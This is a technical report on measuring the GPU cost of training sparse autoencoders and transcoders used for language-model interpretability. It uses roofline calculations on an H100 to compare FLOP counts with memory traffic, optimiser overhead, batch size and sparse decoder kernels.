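# Measuring the hardware cost of sparse dictionary learning beyond FLOP counts

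## What sparse dictionaries compute and how computing cost is measured

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking down the internal state of a neural network. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, called its activations. A single entry seldom has one clear meaning because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse dictionary rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, and many of those directions match something a person can name. Researchers use these dictionaries to find concepts inside a model and to trace how it arrives at an output.

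Dictionaries are trained on GPUs, the processors that run most large neural networks, and training one for the largest models takes many GPUs. Papers usually report the number of arithmetic operations the training requires. That number is easy to calculate, but it can be a poor guide to how long the GPUs are busy, because they also spend time moving data.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer. It takes an activation vector x with d entries, computes F numbers from it, sets nearly all of them to zero, and rebuilds x from the remainder:

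```
p  = W_enc x + b_enc      encoder: F pre-activations
z  = σ(p)                 sparsity rule: most entries become zero
x̂  = W_dec z + b_dec      decoder: the reconstruction of x
```

W_enc is a matrix with F rows and d columns, W_dec has d rows and F columns, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Each of the F hidden units is called a latent. Its row of W_enc is the direction used to detect it, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. A common measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

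Early SAEs used ReLU for σ, which zeroes negative numbers, plus a penalty on the total size of the latents' values. The penalty produces sparsity but also shrinks values that should stay large. Newer rules avoid this shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token and zeroes the rest. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the B × k largest across a batch of B tokens, so one token can use more latents than another. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every pre-activation that exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent.

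BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary widely between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. The rule needs a batch to choose from, which is awkward when the dictionary runs on one token at a time, so at inference they replace it with one fixed threshold.

If a FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication, all of these rules use almost no FLOPs, since they mostly compare numbers, but they take different amounts of time. JumpReLU checks each pre-activation independently against its own threshold, whereas TopK has to find the k largest of F numbers, which requires a partial sort. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give this as a reason why JumpReLU is more efficient to train than TopK. For their own TopK baselines, they switched to an approximate selection algorithm, which gave similar results and ran much faster.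 However, as Bussmann and colleagues point out, JumpReLU's number of active latents can't be set directly. Reaching a chosen sparsity therefore takes a sweep of training runs, and the compute reported for one run excludes the discarded ones.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE reconstructs its own input vector, so it describes what a model represents at one point but not the computation that produced that representation. In a transformer, the standard design of language models, much of that computation happens in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block in each layer that processes each token's vector separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a sparse approximation of this block. Its equations are the same as the SAE's, except that x is the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output.

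Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path, W_skip x, to the output and named the result a skip transcoder. They compared it with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, measuring how much a language model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real output. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 131,072 latents and k = 32, the SAE raised the loss by 1.60% and the skip transcoder by 0.53%. The latents of the skip transcoder also scored higher on automated tests of interpretability. The extra path costs little arithmetic: W_skip has d² weights against dF in the encoder, so in a dictionary 32 times as wide as its input it adds about 3% to the encoder's FLOPs. (That percentage is calculated here. The same words mark every other figure that is arithmetic on published numbers and not a published measurement.)

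A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all L layers of a model at once. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents of each layer read from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. They write to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later one:

```
z(l)  = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )
ŷ(l)  = sum over all l' ≤ l of  W_dec(l'→l) z(l')
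```

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l and ŷ(l) is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. A latent needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the depth. Writing to several layers simplifies the picture of the computation, because a concept that persists through ten layers no longer has to appear as ten separate latents. Ameisen and colleagues argue that this justifies the extra up-front compute, but allow that ordinary transcoders, one per layer, still give useful results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used these less compute-intensive per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 latents each, for the Qwen-3 models.

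### Why dictionaries are wide

A model represents far more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions, and a dictionary can only capture concepts it has latents for. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models at the time, had 30 million latents across all layers.

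Wider dictionaries require more compute because of the encoder. The sparsity rule keeps only k latents, but the encoder must compute all F pre-activations to determine which k, at 2dF FLOPs per token. Wider dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as F to the power 0.65, a trend they expect to break at some point. Under this trend, if arithmetic per token grows in proportion to F, doubling the width multiplies the arithmetic of a full training run by about 3.1 (calculated here).

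Some of this width is wasted on dead latents, which no longer activate on any input but whose pre-activations a standard encoder still computes. Gao and colleagues cite a 34-million-latent dictionary, trained by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in which only 12 million latents were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE trained with them. Two dictionaries with the same FLOP count can therefore differ severalfold in compute per live latent.

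### Four ways of counting cost

**FLOPs** count the additions and multiplications in a computation. They can be calculated from the equations without running anything, and the count does not depend on the machine. However, the term has no universal definition, as *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) notes. Some works, including the survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves the total. FLOPs exclude memory access and communication between GPUs. They also don't show how much of the work can run in parallel, an omission that *The Framework Tax* (2023) lists among the reasons FLOPs often fail to predict real speed.

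Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a run or a single step. It includes every delay, even those from a slow disk or inefficient code, so it applies only to the set-up on which it was measured. Bartoldson and colleagues call comparisons of training time across papers "dubious at best". A fair comparison also has to fix the quality reached. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that a method can reach one quality level twice as fast as its rival but never reach the next. For dictionaries, a time is hard to interpret without the explained variance and sparsity reached.

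GPU-hours are wall-clock time multiplied by the number of GPUs occupied, whether busy or idle. Eight GPUs occupied for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. The measure tracks the bill for rented hardware, but it doesn't show how long the job took. It also depends on how many GPUs share the work, because the total rises if doubling the number of GPUs cuts the time by less than half. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one.

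Converting FLOPs to GPU-hours requires a value for utilisation, the FLOPs per second achieved divided by the hardware's peak. Many published GPU-hour figures are calculated from an assumed value. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that training a CLT for the open model Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours on H100 GPUs "at 50% FLOPs efficiency". They take the number from Ameisen and colleagues, who describe their compute figures for open models as estimates. At 10% utilisation, the same training would take 19,220 GPU-hours (calculated here), so the result depends as much on the assumed utilisation as on the FLOP count.

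Energy is the electricity used, in joules or kilowatt-hours. Operators can read power draw from the GPUs themselves, but a figure for the GPUs alone leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. Energy use also depends on the hardware, and even on fixed hardware an operator can trade power against running time.

Dehghani and colleagues argued that efficiency measures can contradict each other. On identical hardware, they compared a standard transformer with two variants, one that reuses the same weights at every layer and one that sends each token through only a small part of a very large network. The weight-sharing model looked efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOPs, and the other variant showed the reverse. Their remarks on sparsity are the most relevant to dictionaries. They write that skipping zeros can cut theoretical FLOPs by orders of magnitude without an equally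 large gain in speed, because current hardware handles scattered entries less efficiently than dense blocks and memory access takes far longer than arithmetic.

### The roofline model

How much more memory access costs depends on the operation. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave what has become the usual way to work it out. Their model needs two numbers for the machine, its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth (the bytes per second that it can move to and from main memory), and one for the operation, the FLOPs it performs per byte moved. They called this last number operational intensity; arithmetic intensity is the more common name now. The attainable speed is the smaller of two limits:

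```
FLOPs per second ≤ min( peak speed, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity )
```

Put in terms of time, that becomes:

```
time ≥ max( FLOPs / peak speed, bytes / bandwidth )
```

An operation is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. The two terms are equal at an intensity called the ridge point. Below it, the arithmetic units wait for data. The AMD processor that Williams and colleagues used as their first example had a ridge point of about 1 FLOP per byte. Its successor had four times the arithmetic speed and the same bandwidth, which raised the ridge point to 4.4 FLOPs per byte.

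The ridge point is much higher on a modern GPU. Later sections use NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, as the reference machine for their calculations. NVIDIA lists 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 80 GB of memory and a maximum power of 700 W for the SXM version. For BF16, a two-byte number format, it lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOPs per second), marked with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university specification page, the asterisk means "with sparsity" and the value without it is half. This sparsity is a fixed, fine-grained pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. A dictionary's active latents follow no such pattern and change with every token, so the right peak is the dense figure of about 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing it by the bandwidth gives a ridge point of about 295 FLOPs per byte.

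The table applies this to an encoder with d = 4,096 and F = 131,072, first for a batch of 8,192 tokens and then for a single token. The last row is an element-wise addition of two arrays, each as large as the batch's pre-activations. All values are calculated here for BF16, assuming each array crosses the memory bus once.

| Operation | FLOPs | Bytes moved | FLOPs per byte | Arithmetic time | Memory time |
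|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 8,192 tokens | 8.8 trillion | 3.3 GB | 2,675 | 8.9 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Encoder, 1 token | 1.07 billion | 1.07 GB | 1.0 | 0.001 ms | 0.32 ms |
| Element-wise addition | 1.07 billion | 6.4 GB | 0.17 | 0.016 ms | 1.9 ms |

The large product is compute-bound by a wide margin. The addition has 8,192 times fewer FLOPs but still takes more than a fifth as long, because it reads two numbers and writes one for every FLOP. Its arithmetic time is based on the listed 67 TFLOP/s of the GPU's ordinary 32-bit units, since the fast units only multiply matrices. The encoder on a single token has the same FLOP count as the addition and takes a sixth of the time. It is also memory-bound, because the GPU must fetch the entire weight matrix to process one token, which makes the time per token about 295 times longer than in the large batch.

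These times are lower bounds. They assume that data transfer and arithmetic overlap perfectly, and they exclude the delay in starting each kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) and all work outside the GPU. Bartoldson and colleagues compared running time with FLOP count on an A100, the H100's predecessor. For square matrices with about 4,096 or more entries per side, time rose in line with FLOPs. For small matrices, time could be unrelated to FLOPs because it depended mainly on start-up delays and memory traffic.

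Bartoldson and colleagues then timed the whole ResNet-50 image classifier. Splitting each weight matrix into two thinner ones cut the FLOPs substantially but made the network slower. Removing the normalisation steps made it much faster, though the FLOPs barely changed. ResNet-50 is an old network unrelated to dictionaries, and the comparison did not hold accuracy constant, but the roofline model predicts this pattern for memory-bound work. The total size of all the arrays read and written, a rough stand-in for memory traffic, correctly ranked the variants by speed, but the researchers found it too inaccurate to replace timing the network directly.

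## One training step: arithmetic against memory traffic

Training a dictionary repeats one short step many thousands of times. The GPU runs a batch of tokens through the encoder and decoder, measures the reconstruction error, works out how that error depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A few large matrix products account for almost all of a step's FLOPs but a smaller share of its time, because the GPU also makes several passes over very large arrays while doing little arithmetic on them.

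### Six matrix products of equal size

The forward pass has two matrix products, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. The backward pass computes gradients (how much the error changes for a small change in each weight), which takes four more products in a standard implementation. One of the four is needed only for the pre-bias, a learned offset that many SAEs subtract from x before the encoder and add back after the decoder.

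| Computation | What it multiplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | activations × encoder weights | pre-activations |
| Decoder forward | latents × decoder weights | reconstructions |
| Decoder gradient | reconstruction errors × latents | gradient of the decoder weights |
| Latent gradient | reconstruction errors × decoder weights | gradient of the latents |
| Encoder gradient | pre-activation gradients × activations | gradient of the encoder weights |
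| Pre-bias gradient | pre-activation gradients × encoder weights | gradient of the encoder's input, to sum over the batch |

The dimensions in every row are B, F and d in some order, so each product takes 2BFd FLOPs and the whole step takes about 12BFd. This count assumes a dense implementation, which multiplies by the zeros in z like any other number. Gao and colleagues say sparse kernels can save at most a factor of six, which fits this count because only the encoder forward pass has to stay dense. The pre-bias product is the easiest to avoid, because summing the pre-activation gradients over the batch before multiplying by the encoder weights gives the same d values with almost no work.

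### The encoder product at two batch sizes

This example trains an SAE with F = 65,536 latents on activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, which have d = 2,304 entries. It uses a batch of 4,096 tokens and runs in BF16 on one H100. The figures are all lower bounds, calculated here with the roofline model.

The encoder product takes 1.24 trillion FLOPs, or 1.25 ms at the dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The reference page *Peak FLOPS* derives that peak from 528 matrix units (tensor cores), each performing 1,024 FLOPs per clock cycle at 1.83 GHz. It warns that such figures are somewhat contrived because the speed a processor can sustain depends on heat.

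Over the same product the GPU moves 0.30 GB of weights, 0.54 GB of pre-activations and 0.02 GB of inputs. At 3.35 TB/s that takes 0.26 ms, about a fifth of the arithmetic time, so the product is compute-bound. The general formula for its arithmetic intensity, with every number stored in two bytes, is:

```
intensity = 2BFd / 2(Fd + BF + Bd)
          = 1 / (1/B + 1/F + 1/d)
```

The smallest of the three dimensions mostly determines the arithmetic intensity. With B = 4,096 the intensity is about 1,400 FLOPs per byte, far above the H100's ridge point of 295. With B = 32 it is about 32, so the product is memory-bound, with 0.01 ms of arithmetic against 0.09 ms of memory traffic. The product becomes compute-bound at about 340 tokens. Above that, each extra token raises the intensity less, because the intensity can't exceed d.

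The other five products use arrays of the same three shapes, so the same formula applies to them if everything stays in BF16. All six are therefore compute-bound at any batch size in normal use when one GPU handles the whole batch. If training consisted only of these products, a FLOP count would predict its time fairly well.

### The optimiser reads everything and computes little

After the backward pass, an optimiser turns the gradients into weight changes. Most SAE training uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale each weight change. The weights and averages normally stay in FP32, a four-byte format, because small changes would be lost to rounding in BF16.

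For each parameter, Adam reads the weight, the gradient and both averages (16 bytes), then writes back the weight and both averages (12 bytes). That makes 28 bytes for about a dozen FLOPs, an intensity below 0.5 FLOPs per byte. The example dictionary has 302 million weights in its two matrices, so the update moves 8.5 GB and takes 2.5 ms. The update accounts for 0.05% of the step's FLOPs but takes twice as long as the encoder product.

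The 28 bytes are an approximation. Training that multiplies in BF16 must also write a BF16 copy of the weights, which adds 2 bytes, and storing gradients in BF16 saves 2. An optimiser that runs as separate kernels, each rereading its inputs, moves considerably more data.

Gao and colleagues also rescale each latent's decoder direction to unit length after every step. Before the update, they remove the part of the gradient that points along that direction, since the rescaling would undo its effect. The rescaling is optional for TopK SAEs, but they found that it slightly improved reconstruction and kept it. If the code reads each direction once per operation, the two operations together move 20 bytes per decoder weight and take 0.9 ms in the example. Code that reads the arrays twice takes 1.4 ms.

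They also keep a slowly moving average of all the weights, which makes training a little less sensitive to the learning rate. They say this adds little overhead, which is true at their batch size, but in the example it would add another 0.7 to 1.1 ms per step, close to the time the encoder product takes.

### The batch size at which Adam stops mattering

Adam's work per step doesn't depend on how many tokens the step contained, whereas the encoder's grows in proportion to them. Setting the two times equal gives a critical batch size:

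```
encoder time  =  2BFd / peak
Adam time     =  28 × 2Fd / bandwidth

equal when  B  =  28 × peak / bandwidth
```

F and d cancel, so the break-even point on an H100 in BF16 is 28 × 295, or about 8,300 tokens, for a dictionary of any width on a model of any size. Counting all six dense products reduces it to a sixth of that, about 1,400 tokens.

| Tokens per step | Adam time ÷ encoder product | Adam time ÷ all six products |
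|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 8,300 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 131,072 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

All ratios were calculated for this report. The middle column matters more as implementations improve. A team that removes most of the five sparse products still has to run one dense product and the full Adam update, so it needs a larger batch as its kernels improve.

Commonly used batch sizes are below 8,300 tokens. Gao and colleagues report that earlier work tended to use 2,048 or 4,096, and the example in OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, the guide to a current training library, still uses 4,096. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 for most of their experiments. They said this was for parallelism across GPUs, but larger batches also reduce the time spent on optimiser updates. Over a billion tokens, the two batch sizes require nearly the same number of FLOPs, and the example's encoder products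 take 305 seconds with either. The Adam updates, however, take 616 seconds with batches of 4,096 and 19 seconds with batches of 131,072 (calculated here).

Gao and colleagues found that batch size made little difference to the loss at convergence, provided they retuned the other settings, but substantially affected the loss reached for a given amount of compute. Many runs stop well short of convergence, and in those a larger batch could process tokens faster but learn less from each one, offsetting some of the speedup. Larger batches also take more memory. In the example, going from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens increases the pre-activations from 0.54 GB to 17 GB, more than a fifth of the H100's memory, unless the code processes the batch in pieces and adds up the gradients before each update.

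The batch in the formula is the number of tokens that each GPU processes between updates. If eight GPUs each hold a full copy of the dictionary and share a batch of 4,096 tokens, each one processes 512 tokens and then updates every weight. The critical batch for the group is eight times that of a single GPU, around 66,000 tokens.

### Pre-activations weigh more in small models

Between the encoder and decoder, the sparsity rule has to look at every pre-activation. Unless one kernel does both jobs, the GPU writes all B × F numbers to main memory and then reads them back. In BF16, that is 4 bytes per number:

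```
write and reread  =  4BF / bandwidth
encoder time      =  2BFd / peak

ratio  =  2 × (peak / bandwidth) / d  ≈  590 / d
```

This time B and F cancel, so the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic depends only on the width of the model's activations. Neither a larger batch nor a narrower dictionary improves it.

| Activation width d | Write and reread, as a share of encoder time |
|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 77% |
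| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 26% |
| 4,096 | 14% |
| 8,192 | 7% |

We calculated these figures for an H100. The shares assume that the GPU writes and multiplies one after the other. If it overlaps them perfectly, only the reread adds time and each share halves. A dense implementation raises the shares because it handles more arrays of the same size. It writes all of z, including the zeros, and in the backward pass it reads the gradient of z, reads z to find which latents were active, and writes the masked result. In the example, these four passes add 0.64 ms to the 0.32 ms for writing and rereading the pre-activations.

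This affects how far timings on small models carry over to large ones. Researchers often test new designs on models around the size of GPT-2 small because the experiments take less compute. Suppose a new encoder needs half the arithmetic but still produces all F pre-activations. Counting only the encoder product and the write and reread of the pre-activations, it would save 28% of the time at d = 768 and 47% at d = 8,192. A kernel that avoids writing the pre-activations would save up to 43% at d = 768 but only 7% at d = 8,192 (all calculated here). A speed-up measured on GPT-2 small can therefore understate the gain on a larger model if the method reduces arithmetic, or overstate it if the method reduces memory traffic. The ratio between Adam and the encoder product, by contrast, is the same for both models.

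Adding up the example at B = 4,096, with the write of the pre-activations hidden behind the encoder's arithmetic, gives:

| Part of the step | FLOPs | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Six dense products | 7.4 trillion | 7.5 ms |
| Adam update | 3.6 billion | 2.5 ms |
| Decoder projection and rescaling | 1.1 billion | 0.9 ms |
| Separate passes over pre-activations, latents and their gradients | under 1 billion | 0.8 ms |

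We calculate that the last three rows account for less than 0.1% of the FLOPs but more than a third of the time. So even if every kernel ran at the limit of the hardware, utilisation could not go above about 64%.

### When a reread is slower than its bytes suggest

All of these memory times assume that the GPU reads at full bandwidth, which it does only when neighbouring threads fetch neighbouring addresses. A scan over a large array of scores can easily break this pattern. No published profile of an SAE step shows how much this slows the step, but a detailed profile exists for a related computation.

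A self-organising map sorts documents onto a two-dimensional grid in which each cell has a prototype vector. To find the best-matching prototypes for each document, the training code computes a score for every document-prototype pair and then searches the scores, much as an SAE computes pre-activations and then picks the largest. Amos (2026) profiled this in *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps*, using 65,536 prototypes on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. In the version based on NVIDIA's sparse-matrix library, the matrix product that wrote the scores moved 10.27 TB per pass over the data and took 15.4 seconds. The search that read them back moved 3.57 TB and took 47.3 seconds. The search accounted for 26% of the traffic but 75% of the time because it ran at only 7.7% of the achievable bandwidth.

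Most of that came from inefficient code. Amos had written the search kernel with one thread per document, so neighbouring threads read from distant addresses. A later rewrite ran 12.5 times faster. If the product's time stayed the same, the reread would then take about 20% of the total (calculated here), less than its share of the traffic. A different kernel kept the scores on the chip instead of writing them out. It moved 37% more data than the original library version but took about two thirds of the time.

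This result is evidence about SAEs only by analogy. The documents had about 11 non-zero entries out of 30,766, so the matrix product needed far less arithmetic than an SAE encoder's, and the search looked for only the best two matches for each document. The result does show how far off a time estimate can be when it assumes full memory bandwidth. At 7.7% of the H100's bandwidth, reading the example's pre-activations once would take 2.1 ms instead of 0.16 ms (calculated here), which is longer than computing them takes.

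### Measured step times from 16,384 to 524,288 latents

Measured times for the training step alone are rare. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) timed this step for BatchTopK SAEs at four widths, as a baseline for their own slower method. The SAEs were for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so d is 2,304, as in the example.

Vafaii and colleagues timed the first 999,424 tokens (244 steps) of a 50-million-token schedule on eight H200 GPUs, with a global batch of 4,096 tokens and the SAE's tensors in FP32. They loaded, shuffled and normalised the activations beforehand and placed them in GPU memory, so the times exclude running the language model and reading from disk. They also excluded start-up, evaluation, logging and checkpoints. The times include the forward pass, the losses, the parameter updates and the necessary communication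 between GPUs, measured until the slowest GPU finished. They ran each width only once, so there is no estimate of how much the times vary between runs.

| Latents | Measured time | Time per step (calculated here) | TFLOP/s per GPU if all six products are dense (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.7 s | 11 ms | 21 |
| 65,536 | 9.2 s | 38 ms | 25 |
| 131,072 | 17.9 s | 74 ms | 25 |
| 524,288 | 70.1 s | 287 ms | 26 |

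Step time grows almost linearly with the number of latents, at 0.54 ms per thousand latents plus a fixed 2 ms. A line through the times at the second and fourth widths predicts the times at the other two to within 2%. This agrees with the theory but is only weak evidence for it, because the matrix products, the Adam update, the pre-activation passes and the exchange of gradients all grow in proportion to F, so a step that spent all its time on memory traffic would also scale linearly.

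The speed in the last column is more informative. At the largest width, the step contains 12BFd, or 59 trillion, FLOPs. Dividing by 287 ms and eight GPUs gives 26 TFLOP/s per GPU. How good that is depends on the GPU's peak speed. NVIDIA lists the same arithmetic speeds for the H200 as for the H100, but a higher memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s.

| Peak used for comparison | Utilisation at 524,288 latents (calculated here) |
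|---|---|
| FP32 on the ordinary units, 67 TFLOP/s | 39% |
| TF32 on the matrix units, 495 TFLOP/s dense | 5% |
| BF16 on the matrix units, 989 TFLOP/s dense | 2.6% |

In TF32 mode, the matrix units accept FP32 numbers and round them before multiplying. The same run can reach a respectable share of the FP32 peak but only a very small share of the BF16 peak. If the implementation left TF32 off, it is fair to judge it against the FP32 peak, while the BF16 peak is the right reference for estimating how much faster the hardware could go.

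All three percentages assume dense products. This is plausible because *Speeding Up JumpReLU SAE Inference with Custom Triton* describes a dense decoder product as the traditional implementation for JumpReLU SAEs, but these BatchTopK runs may not have used them. If only the encoder forward pass were dense and the other five products required no arithmetic, each GPU would achieve 4.3 TFLOP/s, or 6% of the FP32 peak (calculated here).

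A stricter check compares the measured 287 ms with the lower bound for each part. Each GPU handles 512 of the 4,096 tokens. Its six products need at least 111 ms on the ordinary FP32 units, and the Adam update needs 14 ms. The separate passes over the pre-activations, latents and their gradients take about 1 ms. The GPUs must also combine 9.7 GB of gradients, which takes about 38 ms with a standard ring exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. Without any overlap, these times add up to 164 ms, or 57% of the measured time. With TF32 on, the total would be 68 ms, or 24% (all calculated here).

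The measured time is consistent with both bounds, but fits the first better. The unexplained 120 ms or so could come from matrix products that run below peak, an optimiser split into many kernels, and/or the BatchTopK rule, which has to find the largest values among 2.1 billion pre-activations spread over eight GPUs. Timings of whole steps don't show how much each contributes.

The same bounds give an estimate of the gain from faster arithmetic. In BF16, the six products would take 7.5 ms instead of 111 ms. The Adam update and an exchange of FP32 gradients would still take 14 and 38 ms, because each GPU processes only 512 tokens per update, far below the H200's critical batch of about 5,800. The lower bound for the step would drop from 164 ms to about 60 ms, a 2.7-fold speedup from arithmetic that is nearly 15 times faster (calculated here).

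## Sparse kernels for the decoder and the gradients

In five of the six matrix products in a dense training step, nearly all the arithmetic is on zeros. With 64 active latents out of 65,536, more than 99.9% of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. A sparse kernel skips them, which cuts the decoder's FLOPs about a thousandfold and those of the whole step almost sixfold. Running time falls by much less, because the kernel has to fetch scattered rows from memory and needs a list of which rows to fetch.

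### Fetching only the active rows

For each token, a sparse decoder finds the active latents and stores their indices and values in two short lists. It then fetches only the decoder directions for those latents, multiplies each by its latent's value and adds them up. The result matches the dense product except for rounding.

This takes 2kd FLOPs per token instead of 2Fd, but the memory traffic doesn't shrink in the same way. A dense product can read each decoder direction once and use it for every token in the batch. A sparse kernel fetches k directions for each token, and in BF16 it does one multiply-add per two-byte number. That is an arithmetic intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, so the sparse decoder is memory-bound on any modern GPU. For a large batch:

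```
dense decoder   =  2BFd / peak
sparse decoder  =  2Bkd / bandwidth

dense / sparse  =  (F / k) / (peak / bandwidth)  ≈  F / 295k
```

With F = 65,536 and k = 64 on an H100, a 1,024-fold cut in FLOPs gives a 3.5-fold cut in time. The sparse and dense decoders take equal time at F = 295 × k, or about 19,000 latents for k = 64 (both calculated here). The formula assumes that every row is read from main memory. Some latents are active far more often than others, and if the rows for those latents stay in the GPU's on-chip cache, the sparse decoder is faster than calculated.

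A measurement on a consumer GPU, the RTX 4070, is consistent with this. In its own benchmark, *Flash-SAE* (alepot55, 2026), an open-source library of SAE kernels, made the decoder 13.6 times faster, cutting its time from 18.0 to 1.3 ms with 1,024 tokens, 65,536 latents, d = 4,096 and k = 64. The gain came from skipping arithmetic, not from the thousandfold reduction in memory traffic that the documentation credits. The kernel fetches 1,024 × 64 rows, which happens to equal the number of rows in the whole dictionary, so it reads as much decoder data as one pass over the full matrix. Fetching that 0.54 GB at the card's bandwidth of about 0.5 TB/s takes 1.1 ms, close to the measured 1.3 ms (calculated here).

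The gain would also be smaller on an H100. On the RTX 4070, the dense decoder ran at about 61 FLOPs per byte the card's memory could deliver, against 295 for an H100 at its peak (calculated here). The faster a GPU's arithmetic is relative to its memory, the less a sparse decoder saves, so speed-ups measured on consumer cards can overstate the benefit on data-centre hardware.

### What OpenAI's two kernels replace

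The same idea works for most of the backward pass. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote two main kernels for it. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only selected entries of the result.

| Computation | OpenAI's implementation |
|---|---|
| Encoder forward | Dense product |
| Decoder forward | DenseSparseMatmul |
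| Decoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul |
| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices |
| Encoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul |
| Pre-bias gradient | Sum over the batch, then one very small product |

The decoder gradient for each latent is a sum of the reconstruction errors on the tokens where it was active, weighted by its values there. The encoder gradient has the same form, with the tokens' input vectors in place of their errors. Both are products of a sparse matrix and a dense one. The latent gradient instead multiplies two dense matrices, the errors and the decoder weights. But TopK passes no gradient to the latents it zeroed, so only k entries per token have to be computed, each as the dot product of the token's error vector and the latent's decoder direction.

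The encoder's forward pass has no such shortcut, since finding the k largest pre-activations requires all F. One full-sized product therefore remains, along with four small ones:

```
dense step   =  12BFd
sparse step  =  2BFd + 8Bkd

ratio        =  6 / (1 + 4k/F)
```

At k = 64 and F = 65,536, the ratio is 5.98 (calculated here), just under the sixfold limit. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder forward pass used much of the remaining compute and the pre-activations used much of the memory.

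The kernels also require a different memory layout for the decoder. In the usual layout, W_dec has d rows and F columns, so consecutive entries of one latent's direction are F numbers apart. A GPU reads memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so fetching one two-byte entry from each block would waste 15/16 of the traffic (calculated here). Gao and colleagues therefore store the matrix transposed, which makes each direction contiguous in memory. This avoids the scattered reads that slowed the search kernel in Amos's profile of self-organising maps.

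### From a sixfold saving in FLOPs to a twofold saving in time

The example from the previous section (Gemma 2 2B, F = 65,536, B = 4,096, one H100) shows roughly how sparse kernels affect the time of a whole step. The times below were calculated for this report, assuming k = 64 and that every fetched row comes from main memory.

| Part of the step | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 1.25 ms | 1.25 ms |
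| The other five products | 6.25 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Writing the weight gradients | overlaps with arithmetic | 0.4 ms |
| Passes over pre-activations, latents and their gradients | 0.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Adam, decoder projection and rescaling | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Total | 11.7 ms | 6.6 ms |

Sparse kernels cut the FLOPs by a factor of six but the time by a factor of only 1.8. More than half of the remaining time goes to optimiser work and decoder rescaling, which sparse kernels don't speed up. With a batch of 131,072 tokens, that work takes a small share of the time, and the speed-up rises to 2.8. This is still well below six because fetching rows now takes slightly longer than the encoder product.

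Gao and colleagues report a bigger difference at their largest scales, where a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs. This exceeds the sixfold limit, but their optimised version also splits work across GPUs better and uses kernels that fuse several operations to reduce memory traffic. They don't give a separate figure for the two sparse kernels.

Sparse kernels also make it practical to revive dead latents. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that tries to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error from dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest pre-activations. This requires a second decoder pass and its gradients, four extra matrix products that would add 67% to the FLOPs of a dense step (calculated here). They report that the overhead with sparse kernels is only about 10%, because the auxiliary loss reuses the encoder's forward pass, which accounts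 for most of the compute.

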